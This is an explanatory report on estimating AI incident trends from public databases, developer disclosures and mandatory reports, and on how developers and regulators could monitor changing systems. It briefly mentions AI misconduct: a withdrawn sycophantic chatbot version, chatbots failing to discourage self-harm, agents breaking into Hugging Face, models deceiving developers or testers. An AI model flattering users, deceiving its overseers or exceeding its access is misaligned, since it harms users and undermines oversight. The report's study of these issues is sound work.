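Most people who want to know whether AI incidents are becoming more common can't see developers' logs or decisions and have only the public databases. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried to draw trends from these databases, and each needed data from elsewhere, much of it published by developers.

### Four kinds of trend

Mengesha and colleagues sort types of harm into four categories by whether exposure is rising and whether harm per unit of exposure is rising.

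| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst begins with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, usually consecutive years. If experts can't estimate one of these numbers to within a factor of 100, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable.

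Their main example concerns conversations in which American chatbot users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A search of the AIID with a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual people, while three were safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem.

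By the search's estimate, the entries described two cases of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two of the general accounts, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure includes users whether or not they received a harmful reply.

Mengesha and colleagues could not get a total from the database, so they estimated one from other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the estimated number of weekly chatbot users in the United States, which was 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

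To estimate how many of these conversations went badly, the researchers used OpenAI's tests of its own models on what it calls challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT's default model gave the desired response about 40% of the time until July 2025, about 80% in August and September, after GPT-5's release, and about 92% from October, after an update. They assumed that other companies' chatbots did equally well.

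| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Exposure tripled and the harmful share fell by 44%, so the trend is classified as mitigating, although the number of harmful conversations rose.

### Where the improvement comes from

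The harmful share of 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% of responses that OpenAI's tests did not rate as desired. The lower share for 2025 comes entirely from the better test results of OpenAI's newer models. If the researchers had kept 60% throughout 2025, they would have estimated 7.2 million harmful conversations and no change in the rate, and the AIID would still have had the same 12 entries. They assumed the effect of the developer's response rather than detecting it in the incident record.

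The assumption that every company's models improved as much as OpenAI's matters more over time, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Under that assumption, the newer models account for 7.2 − 4 = 3.2 million fewer harmful conversations. If only ChatGPT improved, and it had 60% of the conversations, the reduction would be 1.9 million, leaving 5.3 million harmful conversations and a rate of 0.44. The rate would still fall, provided that rival chatbots did not get worse. By May 2026 Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had not published comparable figures.

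The level of the rate is less certain than its direction. OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. It published no results for models before GPT-4o, so the researchers had to use the same figure for those. However, testing each model on similar conversations avoids the regression to the mean that would affect a comparison of incidents before and after a release.

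### What a yearly comparison hides

Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method treats a spike and reversal within a period as steady change. Their own inputs contain such a spike in harmful conversations. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million weekly users, over 4.33 weeks, gives about 220,000 conversations, of which 60%, or about 130,000, were harmful. Interpolating between their user figures gives roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July 2025, the last month before GPT-5. By December there were seven times as many users as in January 2024, but only 8% of conversations were harmful, which again gives about 130,000.

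On these assumptions, monthly harm more than quadrupled and then returned to its starting point, but the yearly totals rose by only two-thirds. Of the three rates described earlier, the realised rate for 2025 is 0.33, the current-version rate at the end of the year is 0.08, and the no-response rate is 0.60. A regulator worried about the chatbots on sale in January 2026 would want the current-version rate.

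Shorter spikes don't show up at all. April 2025, when OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, has the same 60% as the months on either side.

The method allows for uncertainty in the four estimates. The researchers judged that each harm estimate had a 95% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. The method then draws many possible sets of values. By the researchers' formula, the harmful share falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The method treats the difference between the first two figures, about 68%, as the weight it can classify, and divides it between mitigating and escalating. The published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

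Under the assumptions, the probability that the rate fell is therefore higher than 58.6%. But the uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and the calculation doesn't check whether OpenAI's gains in testing carried over to real conversations.

### A check against mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a better record for comparison, the collision reports that California requires within ten days from every company testing self-driving cars on its roads. The paper borrows from disease surveillance and assigns each month of a harm's history to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The researchers did this for self-driving cars, first with the AIID and then with the California reports.

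The two sources assigned the same phase to 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

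The sources disagree partly because they cover different events. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and many of California's collisions were presumably too minor to make the news. The comparison shows that press-based counts do not track collisions overall, but it does not show whether they track the most serious ones.

The researchers then read the AIID reports themselves, as a panel of experts might. They set aside Tesla, focused on California and picked out three turning points. These were Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 that marked the expansion of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's departure after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They say two of these correspond to shifts in the state's data around the period of greatest risk, but the match is loose, because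 the nearest breaks in California's series are in December 2021 and August 2023.

The test was not blind, because the same people had analysed the state's record. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, though Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars more dangerous around school buses. The expert reading added knowledge of who was driving where. The researchers acknowledge that it identified changes in deployment rather than in the risk per car.

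### An insurer's index

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven, so that insurers could judge whether the technology was becoming more reliable. They averaged four series into an incident index: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic. A second index combined measures of use, such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

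With any one series left out, the ratio still fell, and in 2025 it was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' disclosures and rose 146-fold, largely because some of the 2023 figures were missing.

Those disclosures consist partly of developer responses, such as accounts that Anthropic banned and content that OpenAI removed, so a company that enforces its rules more strictly raises the index. OpenAI's figures for 2024 included a bulk removal of links to shared chats, which the researchers attribute to the company's decision to drop a feature that made such chats discoverable. The index leaves these removals out because they would have made up more than 80% of OpenAI's own moderation actions in that year's data.

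Trout and colleagues list biases in every series. Public attention raises the number of AIID entries, while growing familiarity with AI makes each incident less newsworthy, and they suspect the second effect is much larger. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. Users can report the same content to OpenAI several times. Better detection finds more violations, including harms the company prevented. The researchers argue that counting prevented harms makes the fall in the ratio look smaller than it was, but this follows only if enforcement grew faster than harm.

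Trout and colleagues' closest-matched comparison divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by messages sent to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5%. The combined index fell by an average of about 56% a year. Much of the combined index's improvement therefore depends on comparing different things, such as news stories about consumer chatbots with business spending. Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional because three yearly points are too few to establish a trend statistically.

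### Bounds on under-reporting

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probability can still work out which values of it would be compatible with a claim. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend this approach for the AIID, using the economist Charles Manski's method of *partial identification*, which replaces a single estimate with the range that the data and a few stated assumptions allow. The more incidents may have gone unreported, the wider the range.

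The hypothetical chatbot had 20 recorded incidents in one year and 40 in the next. Suppose we know only that the reporting probability was between 2% and 10% in each year. Then there were between 200 and 1,000 incidents in the first year and between 400 and 2,000 in the second. The true number could have fallen by as much as 60% or risen as much as tenfold.

If reports doubled from one year to the next and the probability of reporting an incident changed by no more than a factor of 1.5, incidents rose by between 33% and 200%. Whether that limit is reasonable depends on what happened between the two years. Reporting might not change in a quiet period, but reports about New Zealand's venlafaxine tablets rose 13-fold after television coverage.

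It is often easier to test a conclusion by working out how much the reporting probability would have to change to overturn it. If recorded incidents doubled, the true number also rose unless the reporting probability at least doubled. If use quadrupled over the same period, the recorded rate per conversation halved, and the true rate rose only if the reporting probability fell by more than half.

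Mengesha and colleagues use survey data to correct for under-reporting of deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and about 62,000 in 2025 about a kind of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives an estimated 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The increase is still 48%, because the multiplier is the same for both years. If the share of victims who complained had risen from 4.8% to 7.1%, the same complaint counts would imply no increase in victims.

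Srivastava and Sah also suggest the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a difference between two groups. For a risk ratio of RR, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). To explain away a doubled risk, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both the grouping and the outcome by a ratio of at least 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. The E-value is the wrong standard for changes in reporting, because doubling the probability that an incident is reported is enough to double the count.

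### "AI is getting more dangerous"

People usually support this claim with a rising count of incidents. Growing use and publicity push that count up, while patches and withdrawals hold it down. In the self-harm example, AIID entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate fell by nearly half.

The claim can be tested when companies must report incidents and somebody measures use. Mengesha and colleagues found that American regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Their method gives the mitigating category a weight of 91%.

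The 2025 mileage is the weak part. It was estimated by scaling up Waymo's own total by its share of the industry, which is 49% by one measure and 68% by another. Using 49% alone gives 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million, while using 68% alone gives 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the fall is fairly secure, though it could still reflect a change in which companies did the driving.

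They could not classify their other three examples, which were cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and the deepfake scams. The harm estimates for the two trends they could classify did not rely on an incident database.

Even a well-measured fall in the realised incident rate includes the effect of every filter and restriction. To support a claim about how dangerous the underlying models are, a researcher would need to test successive models without those safeguards.

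### "This firm is worse"

Comparing companies by their reported bans makes those that look less carefully for violations seem safer. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 1,000 serious violations per million accounts, and both ban the users they catch. If one detects 20% of the violations and the other detects 60%, their transparency reports show 200 and 600 bans per million accounts. The more vigilant company looks three times worse, although its bans may prevent later harm.

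Disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. OpenAI published figures on conversations about suicide when Google had not, so a table of such conversations by company would make OpenAI look like the main source of the problem. A company can also look better in such a table by excluding its riskiest users, who may then move to a rival.

A fair comparison needs one outside party to measure every company in the same way. Austin's school-bus cameras do this for any car that passes, and California collects collision and mileage reports from each company testing self-driving cars there. Researchers could run the same test conversations on every chatbot. That would compare the chatbots' behaviour, but the number of people harmed would also depend on who uses each one.

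### "This fix worked"

Cruise suspended its operations after the October 2023 crash. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that Cruise's collisions in California's records then dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), incidents involving self-driving cars rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the next six months because press coverage surged. The AIID trend alone would suggest that the suspension had backfired. The drop in California's records was real, but it happened because the cars had stopped driving, so it doesn't measure how safe they were.

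A study of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars found that none had a statistically detectable effect on the AI Incident Database (AIID) series. The researchers expected eight of the events to reduce incidents, but incidents rose after four of those. The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 and the suspension of Uber's tests soon afterwards have the same estimated effect, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, because the monthly data can't separate them.

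The study did find a significant result for deepfakes. After TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, the adjusted measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations, which the study interprets as evidence that rules on individual platforms can work. But the AIID recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so the three months on either side would have contained about one incident each, far too few to credit the policy with the drop. The same analysis found that risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. Risk had been unusually low in the three months before, so regression to the mean could explain the rise.

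To show that a remedy lowered the incident rate, an analyst would need the date of the remedy and a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the press, as in Waymo's school-bus case. The analyst would also need the amount of use before and after the remedy. For OpenAI's models, an outside laboratory could give the older and newer versions the same conversations and grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

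### "Next year's count will be higher"

Forecasts from incident counts depend heavily on the chosen model. Public-health researchers fitted three models to counts of deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) up to September 2025, and predicted the average count for the following 12 months.

| What the model assumes | Incidents a month | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| The peak has passed | 2.6 | 31 |
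| Incidents level off | 8.8 | 106 |
| Recent growth continues | 16.4 | 197 |

If the middle forecast were right and incidents followed a Poisson process, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of only about 10, so most of the uncertainty is about the trend. The last eight months averaged 13.2 incidents a month, which is between the middle and highest forecasts.

None of the three models includes what developers or platforms will do next. The researchers fitted them to counts shaped by past responses, so each forecast assumes that companies will keep responding about as often and as effectively as before. A single restriction on a popular image generator, or the release of a better one, could make all three forecasts wrong.

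The way incidents are recorded also makes forecasts uncertain. Reports of recent incidents are still arriving when the forecaster begins, so the researchers multiplied the latest month's count by as much as five. A deliberate search by the AIID's editors, like the one in Kosovo, could raise next year's total without any change in AI systems.

A forecaster could make separate predictions for stated conditions, such as use doubling with no new safeguards, or a planned restriction taking effect in March. This would require developers' release plans and usage figures, and a statement from the database's editors about how they intend to search for incidents. Even then, the forecast would predict database entries rather than harm.

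## Monitoring designed for systems that keep changing

Developers have incident logs, usage figures and the dates of their own fixes, which the public databases lack. But a developer who watches only the number of incidents can still miss that a system is getting worse, because repairs may hold the number steady.

### Control charts and repairs

Factories look for such changes with *control charts*, which plot a measurement over time between limits that reflect its normal variation. When a point falls outside the limits, engineers look for a cause. Charts for counts of defects usually assume a Poisson distribution. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) stresses that a chart only alerts the operators, who must find and correct the problem themselves.

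If a chatbot averages 4 incidents a month, the monthly count has a standard deviation of 2. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 10, and the count would exceed it by chance about once in 350 months.

Suppose updates to the chatbot introduce faults, and each fault causes one incident a month on average until the developer repairs it. The developer finds most faults through testing and complaints.

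| Period | New faults (and fixes) a month | Average days until repair | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 80 | 3 | 8 |

By the third period, updates introduce four times as many faults as they did at first, but incidents stay at 4 a month because the developer repairs faults four times as fast. In the fourth period, the developer can't repair faults any faster, and incidents double to 8 a month. Even then, the count would exceed the limit of 10 in only about 18% of months.

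Charting monthly fixes would reveal the problem much sooner. Fixes average 10 a month at first, which gives an upper limit of 10 + 3√10 = 19.5. About half the months in the second period would exceed it.

Process engineers ran into this problem with automatic controllers, which adjust a machine whenever its output drifts. *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (Tsung, 2001) explains why a chart of the output can miss a lasting change. Suppose something pushes the output 8 units above its target, and in each period the controller removes half of the remaining error. The errors are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, while the total correction grows to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. If the chart's limits are 6 units either side of the target, only the first reading crosses them. Engineers call the brief period when the chart can show the change the "window of opportunity". After that the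 output looks normal, and the only lasting sign of the change is the size of the correction.

Whether charting the corrections or the output detects a shift sooner depends on how the process naturally drifts. Tsung simulated four processes with different patterns of drift, each 10,000 times, and set each chart to give a false alarm about once in 370 periods. In one process, the output chart took 41 periods on average to detect a shift and the corrections chart took 8. In another, the output chart took 3 and the corrections chart took 56. The output chart was also faster in the other two. Engineers rarely know in advance which kind of process they have, so Tsung recommends monitoring both. Using two charts can produce up to twice as many false alarms, but engineers can prevent this by widening the limits from 3 standard deviations to about 3.2.

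The idea of charting a process that already has a controller seems to date from 1988, when the engineer MacGregor proposed it, according to *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992). MacGregor compared automatic control to "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". Vander Wiel and colleagues worked on a General Electric polymer resin process in which operators varied the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity near 100 units. They calculated what the viscosity would have been if every batch had received the normal 50 gallons of catalyst. The calculated viscosity drops sharply from batch 84 onwards.

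This is the industrial equivalent of a no-response rate, and calculating it requires knowing the effect of each correction. The plant's rule of thumb was that a gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units. The first data set gave an estimate of about 1.1 units, and the researchers eventually used 1.5.

AI fixes have no common unit like a gallon, so a developer would need several rough measures. It could track the number of fixes, their size (such as the share of conversations that a new filter alters), and their urgency (such as the hours from first report to release). In the chatbot example, the number of fixes quadrupled and the repair time fell from 12 days to 3. Hiring more engineers could also cause either change, so a signal on these charts is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the system is worse.

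### Medical alerts that change treatment

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that predicts which patients will fall ill. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop a complication without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Only 10 patients develop the complication, so the alert seems to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%.

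Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose checking the predictions only on patients who got no extra treatment. These patients tend to be at lower risk, so the method compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. It is valid if the doctor's decision, among patients with the same predicted risk, is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, or if any bias in the decisions stays constant over time. The method keeps a running total (a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM) of the gaps between predictions and outcomes, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit set to cap the rate of false alarms.

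In simulations, retraining the prediction model delayed the alarm. After a large change in patients' risks, the median alarm came 80 patients later than it did without retraining. After a small change, fewer than half of the simulations with retraining produced an alarm, because retraining often corrected the model before enough evidence had built up. The researchers describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating. The lack of an alarm correctly reflected the current model's performance, but it did not reveal that the patients had changed.

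Doctors' trust in the alerts could also delay detection of the model's errors. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model had become inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few untreated patients were left to reveal the errors. When the errors were spread across low-risk and high-risk patients, trust had little effect on detection time.

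The researchers then applied the method to records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. When they left the model unchanged, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that a change had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they retrained the model after every 10 patients, the chart raised no alarm. The comparison is imperfect because they started monitoring the retrained model only in October 2020, after the apparent change.

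A second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. A simple chart that ignored the effect of these appointments was the fastest method at detecting a decline that affected every patient, but among the slowest in some other settings. Its early detection was partly an accident, because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began acting on its predictions.

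For the AI products in public incident databases, the equivalent of an untreated patient is a conversation or task that no filter or human reviewer altered. A developer could grade a sample of these. The method also requires separate data for updating the model and for monitoring it. In the surgical example, 40% of the patients' records went to retraining and 60% to monitoring. A developer who trains a model on incident reports should likewise set some reports aside to test it.

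These methods suit predictions that doctors can later compare with an outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) leaves chatbots, agents and their feedback loops to future work.

### How much data a comparison needs

Even with perfect records, it takes a long time to tell whether a fix worked when incidents are rare. Suppose a fix cuts incidents from 2 a month to 1. Over the n months before the fix and the n months after it, the expected counts are 2n and n. The difference between the counts has mean n and standard deviation √(2n + n) = √(3n).

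An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 incidents a month to 1, at the usual 5% significance level, requires an expected difference of 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With n months of data on each side of the change, the expected difference is n incidents and its standard deviation is √(3n). Setting n = 2.8 × √(3n) gives n = 7.85 × 3, or about 23.5 months. Detecting a 20% cut, from 2 incidents a month to 1.6, would take nearly 15 years on each side. If only half of the incidents are recorded, both periods double.

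Few AI products stay the same for that long. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to it, about two and a half months apart on average. With that much time before and after an update, the chance of detecting a drop from 2 incidents a month to 1 is only about 14%.

The answer depends on the number of incidents rather than the number of months. A product with 20 incidents a month would need about ten weeks on each side. Developers can therefore learn faster from events that are more common than serious harm, such as near misses or dangerous replies that nobody acted on. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly suggests checking the predictions of a 30-day survival model against 5-day survival as an early warning. This works only if the common event rises and falls with the serious one. A fix that stops a chatbot from using alarming words might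 reduce flagged replies without making anyone safer.

### Logging versions and repairs

Developers could improve monitoring most easily by recording which version of a system was running in each incident, how much each version was used, and when each fix took effect. A fix that is rolled out gradually does not take effect on a single date, so the log needs to include each version's share of use every day.

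A version log has to cover more than the underlying model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists other parts that can cause incidents, such as the system prompt, the tools an agent can use, and the code that connects it to them. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that listed only the model would not have shown this change. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep records of what an agent did and, where it exists, its written reasoning.

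Two trials of health apps that use AI to decide when to send users prompts show what a useful entry looks like. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* reports that a software fault in one trial, Oralytics, left many participants with blank schedules. The team fixed it the next business day and recorded which participants and decisions it had affected. In the other trial, MiWaves, a computer ran out of memory, so the app kept using its old rules for a day. The database recorded when the rules were next updated. An analyst could exclude exactly the affected decisions from a comparison or count them separately.

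Logs don't solve the problem of small numbers, because a product updated every week may have no incidents in most versions. Analysts can pool versions that share a component, such as a particular filter, but other components will have changed between those versions. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer doesn't see their use or their incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting duties to extend along the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system.

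### Fixed test sets and blocked attempts

A developer can compare versions without waiting for incidents by giving both the same test conversations. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 1,000 tests, the new one fails 30, and 20 of those failures are on the same tests. The new version then passes 40 tests that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, those 50 tests would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. This comparison takes hours instead of two years. It also separates changes in the system from changes in its users, which incident counts cannot do.

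A fixed test set becomes outdated as people find new uses for a system and new ways round its filters. A developer who fixes every failure in the set will eventually get a perfect score, however often the system fails in real conversations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends pairing fixed cases with human review of new ones. It also points out that when an AI model grades the answers, the grader can change too. Grading the same human-labelled cases again after each update to the grader would reveal such changes. A further difficulty, according to Matias and Zhang, is that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead the people testing them.

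Counting the requests that a filter blocks gives evidence from real use, and can reveal a rise in attempts even when the number that get through stays the same. If the filter stops 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests one month and 1,900 of 2,000 the next, 100 get through each month, so only the number blocked shows the rise.

The number of blocked requests also rises if the developer makes the filter stricter, and it leaves out every request that the filter fails to recognise. A developer should therefore have people review random samples of blocked and permitted requests. Automatic detection misses a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

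### Held-back groups

The strongest evidence of whether a fix works comes from giving it to randomly chosen users while the rest temporarily keep the old version. Publicity, seasons and regression to the mean then affect both groups equally, as in a staged rollout in random order.

Holding back a group of users removes bias but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. If the old rate is 2 incidents a month and the developer holds back half of the users, detecting a halving of the rate takes 47 months, the same as the two 23.5-month periods of a before-and-after comparison combined. If the developer holds back only 10% of users, it takes about 166 months, because the small group has so few incidents.

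Random assignment may not speed up detection of later problems either. In the second study by Feng and colleagues, it sped up detection when the model had become inaccurate about the option doctors seldom chose, because it produced more examples of that option, but it slowed detection when the errors were about the option they usually chose.

Holding a fix back from some accounts also works badly when the fix protects against deliberate attacks. Attackers who discover that some accounts lack the fix can move to those accounts, so the held-back group will have more incidents than it would if nobody had the fix.

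The main objection to withholding a fix from some users is ethical, because a company that knows its chatbot is harming people would be exposing those users to a risk it could have reduced. If a product has 200 incidents a month and the fix halves them, a company that withholds it from half of users could detect the effect in about two weeks, with about 24 additional incidents. Withholding it from 10% would take seven weeks but lead to about 17 additional incidents, because far fewer people would go without the fix. That may be acceptable if the incidents are wrong refunds, but not if they are injuries or suicides.

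One argument for withholding a fix from some users is that developers often don't know whether it works. Some fixes do nothing or cause new faults. Releasing an untested change to everyone is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group. The argument is weaker for a simple repair that engineers can verify directly, such as closing a known security hole.

Updating in random order is much easier to defend when a rollout has to be gradual anyway. Waymo took nearly two weeks to update its robotaxis, and a random order would not have delayed the last car. For a chatbot, the developer could also run the old version on the same messages and grade its replies without showing them to users. This works only for single replies, because in a long conversation what a person writes next depends on the reply they saw.

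### What the law requires

Three laws require some AI companies to report incidents to governments. Under the EU AI Act, companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027.

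| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What they must report | Deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm from advanced models | The same incidents as California |
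| Near misses | Not covered | Only some, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Publication of reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |

An earlier version of the New York law covered incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version adopted California's definition. According to California officials, even that definition did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

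These laws can prompt investigations, but they won't produce incident rates, because a report filed after a harm contains no information about the millions of uses that went well. That information has to come from routine monitoring, which the EU requires. Article 72 of the Act covers high-risk systems, and Measure 3.5 of the accompanying Code of Practice covers the largest general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how companies should analyse the data. No rule requires the EU bodies that receive incident reports to combine or publish them.

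The European Commission's draft reporting form comes closest to what an analyst needs. It has fields for software versions and the dates when an incident started, ended and was discovered. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that the form doesn't define the end date, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An analyst who confused the two would misjudge which incidents happened before the fix. American car-safety law goes further, since a recall has a dated remedy that the regulator can later question, as it did with Waymo.

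### Proposals and objections

In September 2026 GovAI recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to trace actions to the agent responsible, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

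To improve incident reports, Sidhu and colleagues propose giving each incident an identifier that links its first report to later ones, timestamping every submission automatically, and requiring companies to say whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown. Together with GovAI's proposal that governments check whether promised repairs are made, these measures could give analysts a dated history of each incident and its fix. Companies' published policies are a weak substitute. Only about half of the 11 that Sidhu and colleagues examined described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, although the companies may do more than they publish.

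Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend reducing the burden of reporting, setting common standards for incident reports and follow-up analysis, and documenting conflicts of interest.

One objection is that wider reporting would overwhelm the people who write and read the reports. Reviewers already sort large numbers of automatic alerts, and counting every near miss would add many more. Supporters reply that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. As a compromise that still allows rates to be measured, companies could file full reports on serious incidents and only monthly totals, by type and version, for minor ones.

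Confidentiality is harder to settle because detailed logs contain private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people even after companies remove their names. Deleting the logs protects users but destroys the evidence of what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies retain sensitive records and give them to investigators on request, instead of putting them all in the incident report.

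Calculating rates requires much less than this, because it uses counts of conversations per version, which reveal nothing about any one user. Companies have a reason to keep these counts secret, since they show how the business is doing. A company could instead publish its use as an index, with the launch month set at 100. If incidents rose from 20 to 30 while the index rose from 100 to 300, outsiders would know that the recorded rate had halved, but not how many people use the product. A regulator would need the real figures to compare companies.

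Reforms that encourage reporting would also raise the number of recorded incidents, even if harm stayed the same. Analysts would have to treat the start of each new rule as a break in the data, and regulators could help by running the old and new reporting systems side by side for the first year.
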